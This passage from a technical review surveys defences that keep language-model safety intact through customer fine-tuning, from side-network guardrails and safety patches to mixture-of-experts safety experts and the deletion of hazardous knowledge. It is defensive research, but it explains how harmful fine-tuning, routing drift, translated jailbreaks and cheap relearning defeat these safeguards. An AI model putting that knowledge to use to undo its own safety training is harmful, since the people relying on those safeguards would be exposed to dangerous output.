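Krishna and colleagues did not test their side networks after fine-tuning the main model, in either the main experiments or the appendices. "Disentangled" in the title refers to separate parameters and development, not to durability. The guardrail is vulnerable to the same input drift that often weakens linear probes, and reading every layer could make it either more sensitive or more robust to that drift. It also shares the main model's table of token vectors and its output layer. Full fine-tuning could overwrite these shared parts unless the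 provider keeps a copy of the originals.

Repairing the classifier would take more computation than repairing a linear probe. Training one for a 7-billion-parameter model typically took two to three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, which is a lot to repeat for every customer. Duan's method of mapping new hidden states back to old ones might avoid retraining, but the provider would need a map for every layer, and Duan tested the method only on linear probes.

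### A side network that changes the answer

Krishna and colleagues also trained side networks that help to write the answer. Such a network produces its own logits for the next token, z_side, and the system mixes them with the main model's logits, z_main:

p = softmax(λ z_main + (1 − λ) z_side)

At λ = 1 only the main model's logits count, and at λ = 0 only the side network's do, so λ affects how easily fine-tuning can bypass the side network. Suppose that for the prescription-forgery request the main model gives refusal a logit of 1 and compliance a logit of 4, while the side network gives refusal 5 and compliance 1. At λ = 0.5, the mixed logits are 3 for refusal and 2.5 for compliance, so the probability of refusing is 0.62. If the pharmacy's fine-tuning raises the main model's compliance logit from 4 to 7, that probability falls to 0.27, even though the side network hasn't changed. At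 λ = 0 it would stay at 0.98, unless fine-tuning also changed the hidden states that the side network takes as input.

If λ were always 0, a small network would write every answer. The targeted version therefore sets λ to 1 when the guardrail classifies the request as safe, and to a lower value, such as 0, when it does not.

The researchers tested two designs on Zephyr 7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. One is a small side network that learns corrections to the main model's logits. The other is a copy of the main model's last two layers with a LoRA adapter trained on it. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same preference data as both designs, to represent safety training spread through the model. They measured the harmfulness of answers with StrongREJECT, the percentage of safe answers with JailbreakBench, and conversation quality with MT-Bench.

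| Version of Zephyr 7B | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.2 |
| LoRA safety training | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 46.0 |
| Targeted small side network | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.7 |
| Targeted copy of the last two layers | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.2 |

The small side network matched or beat LoRA on safety and lost less general ability, while requiring under 2% more computation. The copied layers preserved more ability but were less safe than LoRA, and they required almost 8% more computation.

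Much of the benefit comes from the switch. Without it, the small side network cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% at its best setting, and lower values of λ quickly made its writing worse. The switch confines that poor writing to flagged requests. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so part of the safety gain may come from bad answers rather than refusals.

The switch also creates a single point of failure. When the guardrail misses a harmful request, λ stays at 1 and the side network has no influence on the answer. Drift in the guardrail could therefore disable a side network that would otherwise still work.

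### A patch made from the original model

A provider can also restore safety by adding a component after fine-tuning. The completed run cannot overwrite that component, but a later run can.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, make a patch from the original chat model and reuse it on fine-tuned versions of that model, without further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original and record the hidden states at the end of each prompt. In their main version, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful average at each layer and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction v. For each matrix W that writes to the hidden state at that layer, the patch is

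ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

For an input x, the patch adds λ(v·Wx)v to the layer's output, where λ sets the patch's strength. This is a fraction λ of the original weights' output along v.

In the earlier two-output example, ordinary LoRA cut the forgery request's component along (0.6, 0.8) from 5 to 3. With λ = 0.2, the patch adds (0.6, 0.8), which raises the component to 4. It would add the same amount even if fine-tuning had done no damage. It also strengthens the safety component of harmless requests that have some of it, which can cause over-refusal. If fine-tuning has changed the layer's input x (input drift), the patch may add too little.

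The researchers tested the patch on public fine-tuned models, whose makers had trained them for purposes such as coding and cybersecurity. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Original model (number of fine-tuned versions) | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Harmless requests accepted: fine-tuned | Harmless requests accepted: patched | Knowledge and reasoning: fine-tuned | Knowledge and reasoning: patched |
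|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

Only two of the four groups had lost safety on average. One of the eight models counted as Llama 1B versions is the pretrained model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Excluding that model reduces the group's average loss from 4.9 points to about 3.1. The models in the other two groups already matched their original in safety, and the patch made them more cautious than it was. For the 27B models, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6.

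The patch also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. For three of the eight Llama 1B versions, the overall score, which also covers help with cyberattacks, fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points. One of these three instead gained 0.5 points when the researchers built v from ordinary Alpaca instructions rather than their original harmless prompts. They did not test the models on the tasks their makers had trained them for, so we don't know whether the patch harms performance on those tasks.

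The safety gains are uncertain. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote, but all three gave the same label to only 22.4% of them. For the small models, using a single judge could turn the average safety gain into a loss. On the Llama 1B models, RESTA, an older method that adds a much larger set of weight changes, had the same average gain across all four scores as the newer method. It improved safety less (5.9 points against 8.5) but slightly reduced over-refusal.

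### Recovering two layers and routing requests

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, train the added part on the fine-tuned model instead, so it starts out adapted to that model's hidden states. Their method has three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by 10% or 20%, and count how this changes refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Select the layer that increases refusals most when strengthened and the layer that reduces them most.
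2. After fine-tuning, train a LoRA adapter on those two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe responses.
3. For each new request, compare a hidden state with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. Switch the adapter on if the request is closer to the harmful ones, and leave it off otherwise.

The default test simulates a customer whose 1,000 training examples are 10% harmful. The researchers varied the harmful share from 0% to 20% when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On average, the method cut harmful answers from 11.54% to 0.08%, while task accuracy went from 92.39% to 92.32%. Even when all the training data was harmful, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.7% to 0.2%.

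The router helps preserve accuracy on the customer's task. On news classification, keeping the adapter on for every request reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 72.7%. But film reviews and news articles are easy to route because they look little like harmful requests. A pharmacy customer's question about a dangerous dose would be a harder test.

The choice of layers seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. For Mistral 7B, training the adapter on the other layers gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the selected pair. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 0.9% and 0.2%.

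Unfamiliar inputs remain a serious weakness. When attackers translated harmful requests into Zulu, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 66.8% to 61.5%. The published rates do not separate requests the router missed from those the adapter answered anyway.

The router is effectively a classifier head, and a provider could use it to trigger a stock refusal without training an adapter. An adapter lets the model write a more specific answer, and the model may still help a harmless user whom the router has flagged by mistake. However, enforcement then depends on the model's response. If the customer fine-tunes the model again, the router's input can drift and the adapted layers can change, so the provider would have to repeat the last two steps.

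### Merging a safety adapter into the task adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, begin with two LoRA adapters, one for the customer's task and one trained on harmful requests with safe responses. They find each layer's safety directions in the same way as SafeLoRA, from the chat and pretrained weights. They project the task update ΔW_task onto those directions and measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If it falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the update with a weighted average:

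ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold keep the task update unchanged. The merging needs no further training and can run on an ordinary processor.

The table puts these results beside those for selective layer recovery. Both teams used Llama Guard 3 to label answers, but the test prompts differ, and only Zhang and colleagues put harmful examples in the customer's data. All figures are percentages:

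| Method, model and task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, restored | Task accuracy, fine-tuned | Task accuracy, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer recovery, Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 11.4 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Layer recovery, Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 5.4 | 0.2 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Layer recovery, Qwen2.5 7B, film reviews | 3.2 | 0.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Layer recovery, Mistral 7B, film reviews | 49.4 | 0.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
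| SafeMERGE, Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| SafeMERGE, Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four merged models were safer than the chat models they came from, which suggests that the extra safety data taught them something new. Djuhera and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the customer's training data, a form of diffuse safety training. This gave harmful-answer rates of 7.5%, 12.5%, 13.7% and 12.5%, in the order of the table. Training safety separately and merging it in was equally safe for Llama 2 and safer for the other three, with slightly higher accuracy in every case. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the least harmful of several safety adapters and appear to have tuned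 the threshold on the same tests.

Once the safety adapter is merged into the model, safety and the customer's task depend on the same weights again, so further fine-tuning can erode safety as it would if safety training had been spread through the model. But the provider still has the original adapter and can merge it into the newly fine-tuned version.

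## Safety experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A safety component in such a model may therefore process only some tokens, whereas a merged safety adapter affects all of them. Fine-tuning can disable a safety expert without changing its weights, by changing which tokens the router sends to it.

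### How a router assigns tokens

In an ordinary language model, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with N experts in most or all of its layers. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a small matrix, which gives each expert i a score rᵢ. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

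Only the k experts with the highest weights run, and the layer's output is the sum of pᵢ · FFNᵢ(x) over those experts, where pᵢ is expert i's weight and FFNᵢ is its network. Some models rescale the k weights to add up to 1. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and runs eight experts per layer for each token, so only about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active per token.

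Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them. At the end of the prescription-forgery request, the router's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which give weights of 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. Experts 1 and 2 run, and expert 1 contributes most to the refusal. The pharmacy chain then fine-tunes the model, and changes in earlier layers alter the hidden state. The same router now produces scores of 0.4, 1, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 0.18, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.07. Experts 2 and 3 run, so expert 1 contributes nothing.

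In this failure, the router's inputs drift until it stops selecting the safety expert. This can be more abrupt than the failure of a classifier head, which usually loses accuracy gradually as its inputs drift. If the router uses only the top two experts, an expert that drops from second to third stops contributing altogether.

### Why some experts matter more for refusals

Developers do not normally assign refusals to particular experts. The router and the experts learn together, so safety training changes the experts that already receive harmful requests, and it can also change the router. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which harmful requests consistently activated certain experts and the model's safety depended heavily on those experts.

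Much of the effect of ordinary safety training seems to come from changes in routing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained all of OLMoE's weights so that the model would refuse three kinds of jailbreak. Before training, between 10% and 47% of its answers were harmless, depending on the jailbreak. After training, at least 99% were. When they made the trained model use the original model's routing, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. By this measure, between half and three-quarters of the improvement came from sending the prompts to different experts.

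That may be an overestimate, because forcing old routes onto changed experts could damage the model more generally. However, a model trained with the researchers' own method, RASA, lost only 4 to 6 points in the same test. RASA finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than refused requests do. It trains those experts to refuse while the router stays frozen, then trains the router to route a jailbreak like the plain request behind it. Copying only the retrained experts, 10% to 15% of those in each layer, into the original model raised its share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%. A small group of experts can therefore account for much of a model's safety, although the main experiments do not test whether that safety lasts through later fine-tuning.

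### How fine-tuning changes the route

Kim, Song and colleagues call the change in routing for harmful requests "safety routing drift". They measure it at the last token of each request, as the KL divergence between the weights the router gives the experts before and after fine-tuning. In the four-expert example, the drift is 0.44.

Drift grew throughout fine-tuning in OLMoE, Qwen1.5 MoE and DeepSeek V2 Lite, and the models gave harmful answers more often. This happened both with 5,500 harmless examples from Alpaca and with 5,000 conversation summaries from SAMSum mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and harmful answers increased much more with the mixed data.

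Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other, since any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated. The training setup is more informative, because the LoRA adapters changed only the attention layers and left the weights of every router and expert unchanged. OLMoE's rate of harmful answers still rose from 0% to 62% after training on the mixed data. An expert can keep its original weights and still give no protection if harmful requests are no longer routed to it.

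The result does not show how much of the damage came from routing, because the altered attention layers could also have made the model comply in other ways. A direct test would restore the fine-tuned model's original routes and change nothing else, as Liang and colleagues did after safety training.

### SafeMoE: a penalty for changing the route

Kim and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method, SafeMoE, to keep harmful requests on their original routes. (An unrelated method in *Dialectics of Alignment*, by Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), has the same name.) Before fine-tuning, the provider runs 100 harmful requests, which don't need answers, through the original model and saves the routing weights. During fine-tuning, the provider regularly pauses ordinary training, by default once per pass through the data, and takes some steps to reduce the drift from the saved weights, averaged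 across these requests and all layers.

The penalty divides the router's scores by a temperature τ before converting them into weights. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. In the example, τ = 0.5 raises expert 1's original weight from 0.60 to 0.84, so losing that expert increases the penalty more.

The researchers tested three models on data that was about 9% harmful and five larger ones on 500 purely harmful examples. The harmful-answer rates come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests. The last two columns give word overlap with reference summaries for SAMSum, exact matches for database queries, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test for the purely harmful data. All figures are percentages:

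| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, SafeMoE | Score, ordinary | Score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | SAMSum, part harmful | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE | Database queries, part harmful | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | SAMSum, part harmful | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | Database queries, part harmful | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
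| DeepSeek V2 Lite | SAMSum, part harmful | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | Database queries, part harmful | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | All harmful | 2 | 84 | 7 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | All harmful | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | All harmful | 2 | 83 | 2 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | All harmful | 7 | 79 | 3 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | All harmful | 7 | 78 | 8 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

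SafeMoE restored nearly all of the lost safety in most cases, with little loss in task performance. It added 17 seconds to a training run of 809 seconds. Rival methods did worse on the three smaller models. With DeepSeek on SAMSum, for example, mixing safe examples into the data left 25% of answers harmful, and SaLoRA's projection left 66% harmful.

SafeMoE also worked when training updated all of OLMoE's weights, including the experts. The harmful-answer rate was 2%, compared with 58% without the penalty. The researchers see this as confirmation that routing is central to safety. But the penalty may also preserve safety in other ways, such as by keeping the input to later layers stable. In the LoRA runs, the routers were frozen, so the penalty could reduce drift only by pulling hidden states back towards their original values.

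These results all involve harmful training data, so they don't show how much SafeMoE would help the pharmacy chain. The method is also better at preserving existing safety than at adding more. When Liang and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks that already worked on OLMoE, the share of harmless answers rose by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

### SEAL: safety in an expert that always runs

Some mixture-of-experts models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. The layer's output is then

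h = Σ shared experts' outputs + Σ chosen experts' weighted outputs

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) places additional safety training in the shared experts. Concentrating safety in a few experts can make it easier to disable, but shared experts at least don't depend on the router to activate them. It trains LoRA adapters on the shared experts alone, using DPO on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The adapters contain at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model. A variant, SEAL++, also penalises changes to neurons in the shared experts that already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

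The researchers then tested whether the added safety survived fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Harmful requests, original | Harmful requests, SEAL | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, SEAL | After harmful fine-tuning, original | After harmful fine-tuning, SEAL | After harmful fine-tuning, SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
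| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 33.8 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |

SEAL made the models safer against harmful requests and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks, while average scores on five ability tests fell by less than one point. After harmful fine-tuning, the models with SEAL were still safer than the originals, but none was safe. For DeepSeek, SEAL's advantage on harmful requests shrank from 53 points to about 8.

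A shared expert always runs, but it does not necessarily determine the answer. The attack updated the whole model, so it could overwrite the shared experts directly. Freezing them would prevent this, but the other experts and the attention layers could still learn to outweigh their output. The shared experts also receive the same drifting hidden states as the router.

Some of SEAL's remaining advantage may come from the additional safety data, which the original models never saw. Meng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on Qwen1.5 MoE. They gave the same training to three routed experts per layer, which have about the same number of trainable parameters. The attack success rate on harmful requests was 22.2%, compared with 13.1% for SEAL++. Training the shared expert and three routed experts together lowered it to 8.2%. The choice of experts to train therefore affects how well safety training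 works at first, but this comparison did not include later fine-tuning.

### Protecting the route or removing the need for one

In separate tests of Qwen1.5 MoE after harmful fine-tuning, the harmful-answer rate was at most 1% with SafeMoE and 74.3% with SEAL. But SafeMoE kept correcting the model during the fine-tuning, while SEAL did not. The tests also used different harmful data, test prompts and judge models.

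Like other penalties, SafeMoE works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. SEAL's changes are already in the model, but they provide only limited resistance. SafeMoE also works on more models than SEAL, since five of the eight in its tests have no shared expert.

The methods change different things and could be combined. SEAL's abstract reports an attack success rate of 4.8% when SEAL is combined with a router defence. But this figure matches an experiment that trained shared and routed experts together, and the paper's limitations section leaves combinations with router defences to future work.

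### Adding experts whose only job is safety

A developer can also build safety experts deliberately. (Experts can hold dangerous knowledge for later deletion too, but that is a different aim.) Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, add them to an ordinary model in three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to each layer and select the three layers where it best separates harmful from harmless prompts.
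2. In each of these layers, make three copies of the feed-forward network to serve as safety experts, and add a router. Train the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while the original network is switched off.
3. Switch the original network back on, freeze all the experts, and train only the routers to send harmful requests to the safety experts and harmless ones to the original network.

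For Llama 3.1 8B, this adds 1.6 billion parameters (about 20%) but increases computation by only 7.3%, because each token uses just two experts in each altered layer.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics data that was 10% harmful, keeping the safety experts and routers frozen. They compared it with a version of the same model that had received diffuse safety training on the same safety data. They tested both on 250 jailbreak prompts and counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest of five harm scores. Unsafe answers rose from 9.2% to 23.2% in the version with safety experts and from 22.4% to 66.4% in the diffusely trained version. The version with safety experts also scored higher on mathematics (90.6% against 86.3%), so its safety did not come from learning less. Screening with a guard model during fine-tuning lowered that version's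 unsafe rate to 17.0%.

This is one of the more direct comparisons between a separate safety component and diffuse training, and the component did clearly better, but two other differences between the versions make it hard to say why. The version with safety experts was safer from the start, and the gap in durability is smaller in relative terms, since unsafe answers increased about 2.5-fold with the experts and threefold without them. That version was also the only one with frozen safety parameters. Freezing part of the diffusely trained model too, such as the same three layers, would show whether the benefit comes from having dedicated experts or just from training less of the network.

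The unsafe rate still more than doubled, even though fine-tuning could not overwrite the safety experts or their routers. The layers below them remained trainable, and changes there may have stopped harmful requests from reaching the experts, as in the SafeMoE experiments. Later layers may also have learned to override the experts' output. Measuring routing drift in the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these explanations. If drift is the main cause, SafeMoE's penalty could be applied to the new routers, but overriding would have to be fixed in the later layers.

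## Separating dangerous knowledge instead of safety

Every safety component described so far has to keep working after fine-tuning. A developer can avoid this requirement by confining a dangerous capability to known parameters during training and deleting those parameters before release. There is then no safety component for fine-tuning to overwrite or bypass.

Removing dangerous knowledge also changes what an attacker has to do. A model trained to refuse still contains that knowledge, so fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, for only cents, can be enough to bring it out. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to restore it by fine-tuning on text about the subject. The pharmacy chain's customer-service dialogues cannot restore knowledge of virology that the weights no longer hold. The design can still fail if some of the knowledge survives outside the deleted part, or if someone teaches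 it back. Researchers therefore measure how much data or computation it takes to bring a model back to the level of one that never lost the knowledge.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed a way to control which examples change which part of a network. The developer labels the data and assigns each label a mask, which multiplies the gradients that flow back through the network during training. A value of 1 lets a gradient through, 0 blocks it, and a negative value pushes the weights the opposite way. The masks do not change how the network computes its predictions, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

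The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands stood in for dangerous text. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, directing what it learned from selected words in the forest stories into those neurons. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

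They tested how easily the knowledge came back by retraining the model on 64 forest stories and recording its lowest loss on forest stories it had not seen. They compared the result with data filtering, which trains a model only on the other stories, and with RMU, a common unlearning method. RMU trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states for unwanted text while keeping its hidden states for other text the same.

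When the researchers labelled every forest story, filtering resisted retraining best. RMU raised the loss most before retraining, but retraining undid most of its effect. Once the researchers corrected for damage to the model's general ability, gradient routing was only as robust as RMU. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting ordinary stories, especially when more data was routed.

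A second test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on virology text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. So the method removed something specific to virology, although retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

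### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant that does less damage to the rest of the model. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The training rule depends on the label:

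| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active | Reserved only |
| Not biology | Set to zero | Ordinary only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Active | Both |

The rule for non-biology text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later damages the model less. For biology text, the method computes all the gradients and then discards those for the ordinary weights. Cloud and colleagues' version blocks gradients partway through the network, which also distorts the updates to other weights and lets more of the unwanted knowledge reach them.

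The main reason to prefer masking to filtering is that labels are never perfect. Suppose a model scores a biology fact as a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b is a reserved one. Both start at 0, the correct score is 1, and half of the examples are labelled. A labelled example moves only b, while an unlabelled one moves a and b equally, so b moves twice as far as a overall. Learning stops at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, and deleting b leaves a score of 1/3. A developer who used filtering would discard the labelled half, but training on the unlabelled half would still raise the score to 1.

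Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to predict a kind of text, the remaining error on similar text is small, so it drives little learning in the rest of the network.

Shilov and colleagues found strong absorption when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The researchers also measured the gradients directly and found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights. Leakage into the rest of the model fell as model size grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

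In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until their loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
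| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The full dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so regaining the knowledge took about two-thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. After RMU, regaining it took about a tenth of the full amount.

Masking lasted about as long under fine-tuning as filtering did. Its small lead over the weaker filter may not be real, because masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%, and a slightly worse model may take longer to learn anything. When the masked model was compared with a less-trained filtered model of equal general quality, the two converged late in fine-tuning. The advantage of masking is that it removed more biology than either filter while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

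### Several removable modules in one model

A developer may want to remove virology knowledge from a model for the public but keep it for a vaccine laboratory. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) instead adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Virology text always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can then switch modules on or off for each group of users.

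The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from a removed subject. At every size, the modular models stayed close to filtered ones, both before and after this fine-tuning. So did a simpler design in which a LoRA adapter learns the sensitive subject on top of a model that has never seen it. The adapters worked less well when the researchers switched on several at once.

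As in the earlier experiments, modules did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the data unlabelled, the model without its module predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering or adapters, the model did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Even the 60% figure is high partly because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is general knowledge of English and of how scientists write.

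### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods require training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, described a method called REX for mixture-of-experts models that already exist. Unlike the experts that carry refusals, its added experts hold hazardous knowledge. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text activates most often compared with general text. Copy them to create removable experts, and scale down the originals.
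2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text cannot update the original experts, and general text has to manage without the removable ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the removable experts.
3. Delete the removable experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

Qwen3.5 35B's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU scores, though they make up only 15% of the test's questions.

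Deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score less than the headline figures suggest. The score was still 62.9% after deletion alone, and the RMU step produced the rest of the drop. In the Qwen biology run, the removable experts stayed fixed after copying, so training could separate the knowledge only by letting it fade from the original experts. Much of it evidently remained in those experts or in the attention layers, which this training did not change.

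However, the added experts hold the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned model raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training. A developer who keeps them for authorised users has to protect them from theft, because a leaked copy would undo the removal at once.

The relearning tests used only harmless data. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after taking out the life-science examples. All figures are percentages:

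| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the removable experts | 32.4 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| REX, with the experts put back for fine-tuning and then deleted again | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |

The 42.8% result depends on having the removable experts during fine-tuning, so that they can absorb whatever the model relearns. Only the developer can fine-tune this way. A customer who downloads the public model has to fine-tune without those experts, as in the third row, where the score nearly doubled after training on data with no biology in it.

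That score of 63.0% is almost the same as the score after deletion alone. Harmless fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step, which suppressed knowledge across the remaining weights, and left the effect of deletion intact. Another model, Intern-S2, showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3% after deletion alone and 64.6% after the full method and fine-tuning. Gemma 4 kept part of the benefit of RMU, scoring 55.7% after the full method and fine-tuning, compared with 70.2% after deletion alone. These results are good evidence that removing parameters has a more lasting effect than adjusting them, but also that REX removes only part of the knowledge by deletion.

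Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on hazardous text, so we don't know how much training it would take to deliberately teach the knowledge back. It could take little for a model that still scores 63% after harmless training.

### How long data filtering lasts

Filtering the training data is the natural standard for judging these methods, since a model cannot have hidden knowledge of text it never saw. It also takes little computation, less than 1% of what training needed in *Deep Ignorance*. The pipeline there searched for suspicious keywords, and its more selective version then passed the flagged documents to a small classifier. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to weapons, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

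More recent work makes this protection look weaker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. They also tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79 and took less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

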